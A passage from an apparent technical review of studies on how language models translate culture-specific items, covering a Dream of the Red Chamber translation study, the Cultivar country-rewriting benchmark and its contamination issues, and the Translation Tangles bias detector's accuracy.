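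Some additions are useful. Ito explains that a certain tea comes from Anhui province, which would count as an overtranslation under the same definition. Additions do harm when they are wrong or unnecessary, and the counts don't separate harmful additions from useful ones.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on quality. Qwen3 scored higher overall with reasoning (3.65) than without it (3.30). Its translations were more accurate, fluent and culturally appropriate, but slightly less readable. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, scored well below V3.

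### Five kinds of failure

The paper prints every model's translation of five passages. The table takes one failure from each, with the Japanese put into English.

| Source phrase | Literal sense | Intended sense | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cheng san zan si* (称三赞四) | praise three, commend four | heap praise on people | DeepSeek-V3: "praising three people and commending four" |
| *jijiao* (畸角) | odd-shaped corner | out-of-the-way corner | GPT-4.1: "that warped corner" |
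| *zijia* (自家) | own house | oneself | o4-mini: "his own house (family)" |
| *qiao xifu zuo bu chu mei mi de zhou lai* (巧媳妇做不出没米的粥来) | a clever wife can't make porridge without rice | skill is useless without materials | Gemini-2.5-Flash: "without capital, you can't do business" |
| *xiang bobo* (香饽饽) | fragrant bun | someone everybody wants | o4-mini: "a popular person" |

The first phrase is a set phrase whose numbers only add rhythm and emphasis. In the scene it comes from, people listen under a window to laughter and praise inside, mixed with cursing that also has numbers, "hate five, scold six". Five of the eight models took the numbers literally, as if they counted something. DeepSeek-V3's sentence is grammatical, but it describes seven people being praised who aren't in the original.

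In the second passage, a young woman says that she has a grave for fallen flowers in a remote corner. Four models translated 畸, which here means "remote", by its usual sense in both Chinese and Japanese, "deformed", and gave the corner a strange or distorted shape. Qwen3 without reasoning also omitted the flowers and said that she was visiting a grave. With reasoning, it used *katasumi*, an out-of-the-way corner, which Wang and Di praise for suggesting loneliness.

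**Reading shared characters as Japanese.** The third phrase comes from a saying that compares the novel's hero, Baoyu, to a lampstand about six metres high that lights up other people but not itself, meaning that he sees everyone's faults but his own. In the saying, 自家 means "oneself", but a Japanese reader would take the characters to mean "one's own house". o4-mini gave this wrong meaning and added "family" in brackets to explain it. Wang and Di don't discuss this error, and the shared script may not be the cause, because 家 also means "house" or "family" in Chinese.

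Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 both adapted a Chinese proverb about cooking porridge to Japanese culture, but only DeepSeek-R1 kept its meaning. It chose a Japanese proverb with a similar point, that you can't wave a sleeve you don't have, while Gemini-2.5-Flash substituted a proverb about business that means something else.

Translating the bun as "a popular person" reduces an image to a plain word. The paraphrase is accurate, so the failure is one of expression. Ito kept the bun and explained it in brackets. Wang and Di say the plain word also loses the idea of people competing for someone. The word alone does lose it, but Claude Sonnet 4, which also used the word, added that people were fighting over him.

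Ito often kept the foreign image and added a note, but the models seldom combined strategies in this way. In over 80% of their translations, the models either adapted the item to Japanese or kept it foreign, and they adapted it more often. In CanMT, by contrast, most models stayed closer to the source when given no instructions about strategy. The two studies used different languages and methods, so neither shows how models behave in general. Asking the models for notes might have produced translations more like Ito's.

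These examples show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often each model makes them. DeepSeek-R1 had a mistranslation rate of 52.7%, yet it handled these five phrases better than o4-mini.

### How far the results carry

*Dream of the Red Chamber* is so famous that its text and commentaries are almost certainly in the models' training data. Wang and Di count at least 38 full Japanese translations. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports that a model can get inflated scores when translating a text from many source languages if it has memorised the target-language version.

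However, recognising a book is much easier than reciting it. When Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from English novels in newly made translations, it named the book and author 69% of the time but supplied a missing character's name only 6% of the time. None of the model translations that Wang and Di print repeats Ito's wording. Memory of the book more likely helps a model understand the passages. If so, an obscure novel of the same age would be harder to translate. A modern novel might still be easier because its language is closer to most training text.

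The lampstand saying is a *xiehouyu*, a two-part saying in which the first half works as a riddle and the second gives the point. Testing with new sayings gives a better idea of how much depends on memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models and native speakers to pick the right second half from four options, both for 243 new *xiehouyu* based on puns and for little-known existing ones of the same type.

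| | Little-known sayings | New sayings |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 had probably memorised many of the existing sayings, and the other Chinese models in the test also did much worse on new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro could work out new sayings as well as existing ones. It is also much newer than the models in Wang and Di's study, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably misread fewer such phrases than the study's figure of 25% to 53% of mistranslations suggests. But choosing an answer in Chinese is easier than translating a saying into Japanese, and nobody has rerun the Red Chamber test on these newer models.

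The ranking of the older models is also uncertain. *LLMs and the Translation of Culturally Loaded Words*, a conference abstract by Di about 500 expressions from the same edition, puts ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 at the top and o4-mini and Gemini-2.5 in the middle. The hardest category is language in the abstract and society in the paper. DeepSeek-R1 does badly in both studies.

Wang and Di's study also can't measure translation bias, because it only covers translation from Chinese into Japanese and every passage contains culture-specific items. To find out whether models handle Chinese culture worse than Japanese culture, researchers would have to add translations of a Japanese novel of similar age into Chinese, and sentences from both books that contain no culture-specific items.

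## The same sentence set in different countries: the Cultivar test

A test of translation bias between countries has to change the country and keep everything else the same, which the Red Chamber study did not do. In *CULTIVAR*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) rewrote 200 ordinary sentences to be about particular countries and compared how well models translated the versions into English. The Chinese sentences, for example, have versions set in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

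### Rewriting the sentences

The original sentences come from FLORES, a widely used translation benchmark. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) introduced it as a set of 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia that professionals translated into 101 languages. Later versions cover about 200. Every language therefore has the same content, originally written in English. Chen and colleagues point out that a Hindi speaker in India would seldom need to translate an announcement by Stanford University's medical school into English. A version set in India might name the All India Institute of Medical Sciences instead.

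The researchers used software to find names of people, places, organisations and events in the 997 sentences of the FLORES development set. They picked 200 sentences with at least two names each, leaving out topics such as medicine and science where the names are the same worldwide. They then gave GPT-5.5 each sentence in the source language and its English counterpart. The model replaced the names in both to suit the chosen country, while keeping the grammar, tone and length as close to the original as possible.

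An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, made a simpler change of this kind. One FLORES sentence begins "Since then, the Brazilian has featured in 53 matches for the club". The study changed "the Brazilian" to "the Argentine" and kept every other word the same. A Cultivar version would also change the source sentence and any other names to fit the country, and it wouldn't have to be true as long as it was plausible.

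For each of the 27 locales, one person who spoke both languages and had lived in the country checked all 200 pairs. On average, these annotators accepted 70% of GPT-5.5's versions unchanged, edited 28% and restored the original in just under 2%. But they differed widely, with the Filipino annotator changing only 7 sentences and the one who checked Hindi set in Germany changing 199.

### What the difference in scores controls for

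Chen and colleagues gave each model two scores per locale, one on the original sentences and one on the rewritten ones. Their main measure is the difference:

Δ = score on the rewritten text − score on the original text

A negative Δ means that the model did worse after the change of country. If a model reads Hindi badly, it will score low on both versions, so most of that weakness cancels out, as do the effects of sentence length and grammar. Zhang and colleagues used subtraction for a similar purpose in their exam study. When two versions share a source language, the original score drops out altogether:

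Δ(US) − Δ(China) = score(US) − score(China)

In Cultivar, the English reference changes along with the source. In the earlier study the reference stayed the same, so a model that correctly translated "the Argentine" lost points because the reference still had "the Brazilian". When the researchers replaced every name, even Llama-3.1-8B, whose developer reported no training on FLORES, lost about 10 BLEU points. Cultivar avoids this problem, but the BLEU score for each version of a text is computed against a different English reference.

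BLEU in this study counts pieces of words, so getting a name wrong lowers the score more if the name has many pieces, as unusual names can. Suppose a model gets 19 pieces of a sentence right and one name wrong. If the name is one piece, 19 of 20 pieces match (95%), but if it is six pieces, only 19 of 25 match (76%). Δ also doesn't control for how famous the names are. A Δ near zero can also mean that a model translates both versions badly. SmolLM-1.7B had a Δ of −0.02 but scored only about 4 BLEU on each version.

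### American settings score highest

All 32 models were open and fit on two graphics processors. They included Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 122 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Gemma 3, Ministral 3 and EuroLLM, as well as the specialised translation models NLLB-200, MADLAD-400, Hy-MT2 and Seed-X. None was among the strongest models of late 2026. The table shows the average Δ over all 32 models for the three languages with more than one setting.

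| Source language | Set in | Δ in BLEU | Δ in chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | United States | +0.92 | +1.11 |
| Chinese | United Kingdom | −1.03 | −0.52 |
| Chinese | China | −1.51 | −1.06 |
| Chinese | Singapore | −4.29 | −2.22 |
| Hindi | United States | +1.38 | +1.36 |
| Hindi | India | +1.00 | −0.76 |
| Hindi | Germany | −0.28 | −1.31 |
| German | Germany | +0.02 | −1.25 |
| German | Switzerland | −1.97 | −2.31 |

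The American version got the highest scores in both Chinese and Hindi. In Chinese, it clearly beat the version set in China, by 2.43 BLEU and 2.17 chrF. In Hindi, it beat the version set in India by 2.12 chrF but only 0.38 BLEU. The Indian version scored higher than the original on one measure and lower on the other, so it is unclear which was easier to translate.

Setting the text in an English-speaking country did not help much by itself. The British version of the Chinese text scored only about half a point above the Chinese one on either measure.

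The low score for Singapore may come from the way its names are spelled. The surname 陈 is Chen in mainland China but often Tan in Singapore, where many families use a Hokkien or Teochew pronunciation. The place name 武吉知马 is Bukit Timah in Malay, but a model that spelled out the Mandarin sounds would write "Wuji Zhima". A translator can't work out the right form from the characters and has to know it already. Chen and colleagues didn't check the Singapore translations by hand, so this is only a likely explanation.

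Comparisons between languages are less reliable. Of all 27 locales, Malagasy set in Madagascar had the highest Δ in BLEU (+2.53), followed by Konkani set in India (+2.05). These models are unlikely to contain more knowledge about Madagascar than about the United States. GPT-5.5 may instead have written Malagasy that follows the English more closely than a human translator's would, which would make it easier to translate back. The annotator left 187 of GPT-5.5's 200 Malagasy pairs unchanged.

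To focus on the local content, the researchers also counted how many of the English words introduced by the rewriting were missing from each model's translations. Qwen3.5-122B missed about 10%, Llama-3.1-8B 17% and the smallest NLLB model 29%. These figures are upper limits on the failure rates, because a translation may have used an equally good alternative to a missing word.

### Counting the errors by hand

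A native Chinese speaker who is fluent in English checked how ten of the models translated the Chinese, British and American versions. Several errors of the same type in one sentence counted as one error.

| Type of error | Set in China | Set in the UK | Set in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, apart from romanisation | 133 | 171 | 131 |
| Romanisation of Chinese names | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Idioms and cultural expressions | 10 | 1 | 1 |
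| Numbers and units | 14 | 22 | 5 |
| General translation errors | 66 | 85 | 62 |
| **Total** | **277** | **279** | **199** |

Errors in names, including romanisation, made up 65% of the total, so giving a model the correct names could in principle fix many of these translations. The number and unit errors included the *jin*, a Chinese unit of weight that also caused problems in CanMT, and British pounds, which can mean weight or money.

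Romanisation means writing a name in the Latin alphabet. The standard system for names from mainland China is pinyin, which spells out the Mandarin pronunciation. The 54 romanisation errors account for most of the 78-error difference between the Chinese and American versions. They are weak evidence of whether a model knows about China, because it can spell an unfamiliar person's name correctly in pinyin if it knows how the characters are pronounced.

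American and British names pose the reverse problem. They began in English, and the Chinese text represents their sounds with characters. One FLORES sentence is about Raymond Damadian, a pioneer of magnetic resonance imaging, whose surname in Chinese is 达马迪安 (*Damadi'an*). To recover "Damadian", a model has to know the name or guess the spelling. The Chinese FLORES text sometimes gives the English spelling, as it does here, with "Raymond Damadian" in brackets after the characters. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) raises a related concern, that systems could inflate their FLORES scores by copying names. If GPT-5.5 kept such brackets in the American and British versions, those would be easier to translate than the Chinese one for a reason unrelated to culture. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

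The fairest comparison is therefore between the American and British versions, because both contain English names that were rendered in Chinese and must be translated back into English. The ten models made 40 more name errors on the British text than on the American text. This is better evidence of an American advantage than the comparison with China, though the American names may also have been more famous.

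However, the totals depend heavily on the smaller models:

| Models | Set in China | Set in the UK | Set in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, 35B and 122B | 27 | 31 | 31 |
| The other seven | 250 | 248 | 168 |

The three largest Qwen3.5 models made no fewer errors on American text than on Chinese or British text. Excluding romanisation, they made 12 name errors on Chinese text and 22 on American text, the opposite of what we would expect if they had an American advantage. These counts are small, so the difference could be due to chance. The Qwen models are also Chinese, and Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese models had an unusually large local-language advantage on questions about China. A large American or European model might do worse on the Chinese text, but the hand count didn't include one.

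### Contamination

Seed-X, ByteDance's translation model, had the highest BLEU on the original Cultivar sentences (53.2) but an average Δ of −9.68. Aya-Expanse-8B came second (50.5), with an average Δ of −8.87. No other model had a Δ below −2.3. The likely cause is contamination, where a model's training data includes sentences from the test. The model can then partly reproduce memorized translations instead of translating the sentences.

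In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by deliberately contaminating models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens of public text. They found about 10% of their test examples in that text and removed them from the test. They then continued training copies of each model with test sentences mixed in, either alone or with their translations.

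Training on test sentences paired with their translations raised scores by up to about 9 BLEU in the small model and 30 in the larger one. Training on test sentences without translations had smaller and less consistent effects. The average gain was up to 26 BLEU larger on the contaminated test than on a clean one from the following year, so most of the apparent improvement came from memorization.

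Bloomz, an open model whose developers documented its training on FLORES, is an extreme case. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* reports that the model scored 87.55 BLEU from English to Tamil on FLORES and 0.11 on a different set of sentences. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on FLORES sentences paired with English until it had memorised many of them, its BLEU also rose by up to 16 points in most directions it hadn't been trained on. The same could happen on Cultivar's original sentences, which have the same English references whatever the source language. Seed-X and Aya-Expanse did lose points in most directions when the sentences changed.

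Chen and colleagues only suspect contamination, but for Seed-X there is direct evidence. ByteDance states in *Seed-X* (2025) that it fine-tuned the model partly on the public FLORES development set, the source of Cultivar's 200 sentences. ByteDance filtered its training examples, which may have removed some of the 200, but it almost certainly trained the model on many of them.

The researchers' check for memorisation did not detect this. They looked for translations that still contained words the rewriting had removed, such as "Brazilian" where the sentence now had "Argentine". The rate was 1.2% for Seed-X and 1.0% for Aya-Expanse, compared with an average of 0.9%. But the check would miss a model that had memorised the rest of the sentence and still translated the new name correctly.

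The rewriting keeps most of that wording, so memory probably still helps Seed-X on the new sentences. On the version set in China, Seed-X scored 41.9 BLEU and Qwen3.5-122B 38.5, yet the inspector found 21 errors in Seed-X's translations and only 9 in Qwen's. For most of the other models, a higher BLEU score went with fewer errors. Δ may therefore understate how much contamination raised the original score.

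The case against Aya-Expanse is weaker. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) say in *Aya Expanse* that they kept Global MMLU out of the model's training data, but they don't say the same about FLORES, and they don't itemise the training text. The large drop is suspicious, but it could have another cause.

The average Δ over all 32 models is −0.49 BLEU, which suggests that the rewritten text was slightly harder, but it rises to +0.10 without Seed-X and Aya-Expanse. The average chrF Δ also rises without them, from −1.10 to −0.77, but stays negative. A small penalty for local content may therefore remain, though only chrF shows it.

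All eight specialised translation models, including Seed-X, had a negative Δ in BLEU, while 18 of the 24 general-purpose models had a positive one. Chen and colleagues conclude that specialised models are less robust to local content, but mild overfitting to FLORES would produce the same pattern. A lower Δ also doesn't make a model a worse translator. Hy-MT2-30B had a Δ of −2.28 and still got the highest BLEU of any model on the rewritten text (45.8).

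Its successor, *Hy-MT3* (2026), came out in November and reports large gains on FLORES, especially between Chinese and low-resource languages, where one automatic score for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 63.9 to 91.5. Some of that gain is probably real progress, but a test on rewritten sentences would show how much depends on FLORES itself.

The rewriting makes little difference when choosing between models. In every locale, the rankings on original and rewritten sentences had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.80, so about nine in ten pairs of models stayed in the same order. Cultivar is more useful for spotting individual models whose FLORES scores are too high.

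### How strong is the evidence of an American bias?

Chen and colleagues conclude that there is a "pervasive US-centric bias", which they attribute to the models' training data. Comparing countries within one language is a good way to look for such a bias, and the American version did better in both languages on both measures. Contamination of Seed-X doesn't explain this result. That model scored 5.44 BLEU higher on American settings than on Chinese ones, but excluding it would only reduce the average advantage from 2.43 to about 2.3.

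"Pervasive" is still too strong. Only two of the 21 languages had an American version, and in Hindi its BLEU advantage over the Indian version was small. In the hand-checked group, the American version's advantage over the Chinese one ranged from 0.15 to 1.91 BLEU for the nine models other than Seed-X, all below the average for the full set. Many models are therefore less biased than the headline figure suggests.

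Using 32 models can also make the result look more certain than it is, because they all translated the same 200 sentences. Averaging over the models doesn't remove the effect of an unlucky choice of names. Each version also depended on one annotator's judgement. In Hindi, the annotator who checked the American version restored the original 34 times, compared with 7 for the Indian version. About a sixth of the American version is therefore unchanged FLORES text, which pulls its Δ towards zero and may hide part of the advantage.

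GPT-5.5's choice of names is a more serious problem. If it used New York and Harvard in the American version but a small town and a provincial college in the Chinese one, the American sentences would be easier for any translator. Matching the names by how often they appear on the web would remove this effect, but it might also remove part of the bias. American places get more coverage in English, so an ordinary American town may well appear more often in a model's training text than a Chinese town of the same size. Matching towns by population would test for bias from this unequal coverage, and matching names by web frequency would test whether any bias towards America remains after accounting for exposure. Cultivar did neither, and Chen and colleagues didn't examine any model's training text, so their explanation of the cause is untested.

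Good evidence shows that many small and mid-sized open models translated these American versions better than the Chinese and British ones. This finding doesn't extend to the strongest models, since the study tested none of them and the error counts of the three largest Qwen models already showed no such advantage.

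## Law, medicine and literature: counting bias by language pair

Cultivar isolates the effect of a country by setting the same sentences in different countries. Most test collections don't allow this, because each language and subject has its own texts. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) used such collections for their benchmark, Translation Tangles, to compare how well open models translate law, medicine and literature. They also wrote a program that searches translations for cultural and other bias, and compared language pairs by the number of flags it raised.

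### Pairs and models

The general test covers 12 language pairs in both directions. Eleven pair English with Czech, German, Russian, Finnish, Lithuanian, Estonian, Gujarati, Kazakh, Bengali, Chinese or Turkish, and the twelfth pairs French with German. Most of the sentences come from news. The results cover 13 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, including Gemma, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen2.5. Eight models took the specialist tests: Llama-3.2-90B, two hosted versions of Llama-3.3-70B, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

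Llama-3.2-90B scored between 19.6 BLEU (from Kazakh) and 44.2 (from German) when translating into English. It scored 0.47 from English to Turkish, which the researchers read as a sign that models still fail on some distant pairs. But its chrF, which measures shared character sequences, was 54.9 for Turkish, almost the same as for Finnish (55.7), where its BLEU was 15.2. Gemma-2-9B had a lower chrF for Turkish (51.0) but a BLEU of 18.0. A translation with that much character overlap must share more than a few words with the reference, so the near-zero BLEU is probably a calculation error.

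### Is literature harder, or is Kazakh?

The specialist tests use three public collections.

| Domain | Directions | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Law (EU legal documents) | English to Spanish, French, Polish, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Greek and German | 39.5 |
| Medicine | English to French, Croatian, Italian, Polish, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Finnish | 26.7 |
| Literature | All six directions between Kazakh, Russian and English | 12.4 |

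By the rough guide in Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, the legal translations are understandable to good, the medical ones convey the gist but have significant grammatical errors, and the literary ones are hard to follow. The literary collection shares no translation direction with the other two, so its low score could come from the kind of text or from the languages.

Sayeedi and colleagues give the scores for each direction in an appendix, so we can compare literature with news in the same languages. The first column of figures below shows the average across the eight models, and the other two are for Llama-3.2-90B alone.

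| Direction | Literature, eight models | Literature, Llama-3.2-90B | News, Llama-3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Kazakh | 2.9 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Kazakh to English | 18.2 | 25.5 | 19.6 |
| English to Russian | 15.5 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| Russian to English | 29.6 | 30.9 | 35.3 |

Llama-3.2-90B averages about 20 on both literature and news. The other two models tested on both did better on literature. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 15.3 on literature and 9.6 on news, and Mixtral averaged 10.9 and 9.6. Within literature, scores differ tenfold depending on the direction of translation. Much of the gap between law and literature therefore seems to come from Kazakh and Russian, but measuring how much would require legal texts in those languages or novels in Spanish and French.

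BLEU adds to the problem by favouring texts with fixed wording. A standard clause in an EU regulation has a set wording in every official language, and a model that has learnt it will match the reference word for word. A sentence in a novel can be translated well in many ways, so even a good translation will match less of its reference. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested automatic metrics on translations of matched quality and found that the metrics' score ranges differ between languages, which makes an average over several translation directions misleading. Microsoft's *What is a BLEU score?* advises comparing scores only within the same test set, language pair and translation engine.

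Law and medicine are easier to compare because six directions appear in both collections. Legal text scored 8 to 17 points higher in all six, which suggests that medical text is harder for these models, or at least harder to match to a reference. However, the published tables contain errors. Each of the eight models has exactly the same score on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, for legal Polish as for medical Croatian, and for legal Romanian as for medical Finnish. Different texts in different languages would not produce eight identical pairs of scores, so some of these figures must be wrong. The legal BLEU scores in the appendix also average about 34, not 39.5. Legal text probably does score higher than medical text, but someone needs to recalculate the figures to confirm it.

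### Specialist errors that change the facts

A high score in law wouldn't show that the facts are right either. Thellmann and colleagues, whose study of machine-translated exam questions helped to estimate translation loss in the exam comparison, collected errors of this kind from DeepL's translations:

- A law question concerns a 200-acre tract of land. The Danish version first has 200 acres and later 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times as much land.
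- A medical question describes a 14-year-old boy who is embarrassed because he has grown breasts. The French version later calls him *cette patiente*, a female patient. The question is about a condition of male patients, and the translation turns it into one about female breast development.
- In another law question, the estates of two dead people sue a company. In Romanian, their wealth sues it.
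- A history question covers the years 600 to 1450 C.E. The French version moves them to before the common era.

The Romanian error involves a culture-specific item. In American law, an estate can act in court on behalf of someone who has died, whereas in civil-law countries such as Romania the property generally passes straight to the heirs. The dictionary has a word for the property but not for the party that sues. An Estonian translation of a mathematics problem has a similar fault. Sixty seasonal workers are meant to play Santa's elves in a department store, but the Estonian word means ghosts or goblins. This doesn't change the answer to the problem, but the errors involving acres, the patient's sex and estates could change the answers to theirs.

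To estimate how much translation errors lower scores, the researchers analysed the answers of eight open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Command A, to 651 translated questions. A regression compared questions with and without a marked error, controlling for language, dataset, model, faults in the English original, and whether the same model had solved the question in English. The estimated drop was about 4.3 points overall, the figure used earlier for the exam questions. Among questions that a model had solved in English, a marked error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6 to 11 points, depending on which of four models marked the errors.

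Removing the estimated effect of the translation errors hardly changed the ranking of the eight models. The errors lowered every model's score by roughly the same amount, so a translated exam can still show which model is better, even though it understates every model's ability.

GPT-5.2 marked an error in 63% of the translations, but some of these had only minor faults of style, and the marking is far from exact. On 225 texts that professional linguists also checked, the linguists marked about six errors per text and GPT-5.2 about three, and the two often disagreed on which words were wrong. The 63% also combines school science, mathematics and 57 exam subjects, with no separate figure for law or medicine. DeepL is a dedicated translation service, and a language model might make fewer errors of this kind or different ones.

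### How the bias detector works

Translation Tangles looks for errors that harm the representation of a group. It has six labels: cultural, sociocultural, gender, racial, religious and social bias. The detector compares an English translation with its reference, without looking at the source, in three steps:

1. A program called spaCy finds the names in both texts. A name that appears only in the translation counts as a possible sign of bias, and its type determines the label. A person's name means gender bias, a country or city means sociocultural bias, and a nationality can mean cultural, religious or racial bias.
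2. The detector looks for words from fixed lists. A listed word that appears in only one of the two texts also counts. The gender list includes "he", "her", "nurse" and "engineer". The cultural list has 20 entries, among them "sari", "Diwali", "Christmas", "rice", "tea" and "sushi".
3. Another model turns each text into a vector. The detector raises a flag only if the first or second step found something and the similarity of the vectors is below 0.75.

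The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(T, R) = (E_T · E_R) ÷ (‖E_T‖ × ‖E_R‖)

Here E_T is the vector of the translation and E_R is the vector of the reference. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and texts with similar meanings usually score close to 1. Sayeedi and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75 because the number of flags levelled off around that value. They describe this as a balance between precision and recall, but their curve shows the number of flags without separating correct ones from false alarms.

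These rules fit culture-specific items poorly, as the pipa and Cao Cao examples from CanMT show. Neither "pipa" nor "banjo" is on any list, so the keyword step would find nothing when one replaces the other. A word-for-word translation of the Cao Cao saying keeps his name, but a good reference wouldn't contain it, so the detector would count the added name as a sign of gender bias. The detector would probably miss the hectares too, because no list contains units of measurement.

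Because of the third step, the detector flags only translations whose meaning seems to differ from the reference. A faithful translation with a subtle slant would usually score above 0.75 and not be flagged. This creates a further difficulty, because Sayeedi and colleagues cite the large number of flags for Gujarati, where many translations were grammatically correct, as evidence that a translation can be accurate and still biased.

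### Why bad translations collect flags

The detector raised 1,902 flags: 798 for cultural bias, 744 for sociocultural bias, 265 for gender bias and 95 for the other three types. Gujarati to English had the most flags, with 220, of which 183 were for cultural bias, while German to English had 46 in total. Sayeedi and colleagues see this as evidence of systematic weaknesses in translating from underrepresented languages.

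The table lists the reported flag counts beside translation quality, given as BLEU scores averaged over the eight largest models in the general test.

| Direction | Flags of all types | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarati to English | 220 | 19 |
| Kazakh to English | 177 | 11 |
| Finnish to English | 172 | 23 |
| Lithuanian to English | 171 | 17 |
| Chinese to English | 93 | 27 |
| German to English | 46 | 36 |

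The two best-translated languages have the fewest flags, as we should expect from the rules, whatever the texts are about. Suppose the reference is "He drank his tea and went to the market" and a weak model writes "The drink finished and the shop was gone". The translation omits "he", "his" and "tea", which can trigger one gender flag and one cultural flag even though nothing in it is biased against anyone. The meaning has changed too, so the similarity is probably low enough to confirm both flags.

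Extra text can cause false alarms, just as bad text can. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-9B translated an Estonian sentence about wanting to win at everything in life, then offered to translate more Estonian phrases. The similarity fell to 0.42, and the detector reported sociocultural bias. Gemma-2-9B had the most flags of any model, including 290 for sociocultural bias, even though it translated several languages well. If it often added such offers, they would explain its count better than prejudice would. Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem on a larger scale. Its Gujarati translations needed nearly five edits for every word of the reference, which is only possible when the output is much too long. Longer output gives the detector more names and keywords to find.

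Translation quality doesn't fully explain the number of flags, since Kazakh had the worst translations but fewer flags than Gujarati. The word lists are a likely reason. At least six of the 20 cultural entries are South Asian ("sari", "Diwali", "Holi", "puja", "curry" and "yoga"), while none is specific to Germany, Finland or Kazakhstan. News from Gujarat will contain more of these words, so a model has more chances to lose one in translation. But a model could mistranslate every German custom in the test without triggering the cultural list.

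The researchers also report counts rather than rates, and they don't say how many translations the detector examined for each language pair. A language with more test sentences would get more flags even if its translations were equally good.

### What people made of the flags

Sayeedi and colleagues first checked the flags with a model judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash. It received the reference, the translation and the list of bias types, but not the source sentence. It confirmed 928 of the 1,902 flags (49%), including 9 of the 66 for racial bias. The instructions included a sample answer that reported both gender and cultural bias, which may have made the judge more likely to report bias.

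They then had people label 1,439 translations. Two annotators worked separately without seeing the flags, and a third settled disagreements. Neither system did well:

| | Detector | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and biased according to people | 313 | 299 |
| Flagged, but not biased | 832 | 552 |
| Not flagged, but biased | 0 | 14 |
| Not flagged and not biased | 294 | 574 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 27.3% | 35.1% |
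| Recall (share of biased translations flagged) | 100% | 95.5% |

Even 27.3% flatters the detector, because of how the researchers chose the sample. They took 851 of the 928 cases that both systems had flagged, but only 294 of the 974 that the detector alone had flagged. The other 294 were cases that neither had flagged. People found no bias in that last group, so all 14 cases that the judge missed must come from the middle one. The rates are therefore 299 out of 851 (35%) where both systems agreed and 14 out of 294 (5%) where only the detector raised a flag. Applied to all the flags, they give

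928 × 0.351 + 974 × 0.048 ≈ 372 correct flags, or 372 ÷ 1,902 ≈ 20%.

About four flags in five were false alarms.

The confirmed cases aren't all serious either. In one, the translation of a Russian text called a building on a riverbank a "temple", where the reference has "church". The Russian word was probably *khram*, which can mean either. This is a real failure with a culture-specific item, because a reader could well picture the wrong religion. In another, "Christ's message of fraternity" became the teachings of Jesus about brotherhood. The annotators counted this as religious bias because "Christ" expresses a belief about Jesus that the name alone doesn't, though others might call it a reasonable translation.

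### What "100% recall" leaves open

The detector's perfect recall depends on people having found no biased translations among the 294 that neither system flagged. A single one would have brought recall below 100%, and a sample of this size can easily miss rare cases.

Suppose a share p of all unflagged translations is biased. The chance of finding no bias in n of them drawn at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a suspected side effect, since the absence of cases doesn't prove a drug is safe.

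With 294 translations, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 294, or about 1%. That could still be many biased translations, depending on how many the detector left unflagged, which the paper doesn't report. If it left 10,000 unflagged, it could have missed up to about 100 biased ones, compared with the estimated 372 it found, and its true recall could be as low as 78%. With 100,000, it could have missed up to about 1,020, and recall could be as low as 27%. The rule also holds only if the 294 were picked at random, and the paper doesn't say that they were.

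### Does Gujarati get more biased translations than German?

This detector raised more flags for Gujarati than for German with these models, but that doesn't show that the models are more biased against Gujarati speakers or their culture, because the share of false alarms may differ between the two languages. If 20% of the flags were right for both, Gujarati would have 44 biased translations and German 9. If only 10% were right for Gujarati and 50% for German, the numbers would be 22 and 23. A lower share of correct flags for Gujarati is plausible, since poor translations produce many false alarms. Sayeedi and colleagues don't report the human labels by language pair.

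The detector also ran only on translations into English, so its results don't show whether a model that misrepresents Gujarati life to English readers also misrepresents English life to Gujarati readers. The ranking of pairs therefore can't be used to compare the two directions of one pair. A test like Cultivar is better controlled for comparing countries.

The flags are more useful for choosing which translations people should read first. The detector processed all the translations in under nine minutes on an ordinary processor, and real bias was seven times as common among the cases that the judge also confirmed as among the rest. Sayeedi and colleagues have published the labelled translations, so other researchers could count the confirmed cases for each language pair. They would still need the number of translations examined and a measure of general translation quality to tell bias against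 a culture from a weak command of its language.

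## What automatic scores miss in culture-loaded text

Most flags from the keyword detector in Translation Tangles were false alarms. Ordinary translation scores tend instead to miss real errors, as BLEU did with the banjo. *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such scores agree with people on whether a culture-specific item has survived translation. Its benchmark, CulT-Eval, covers only Chinese to English.

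### The CulT-Eval sentences

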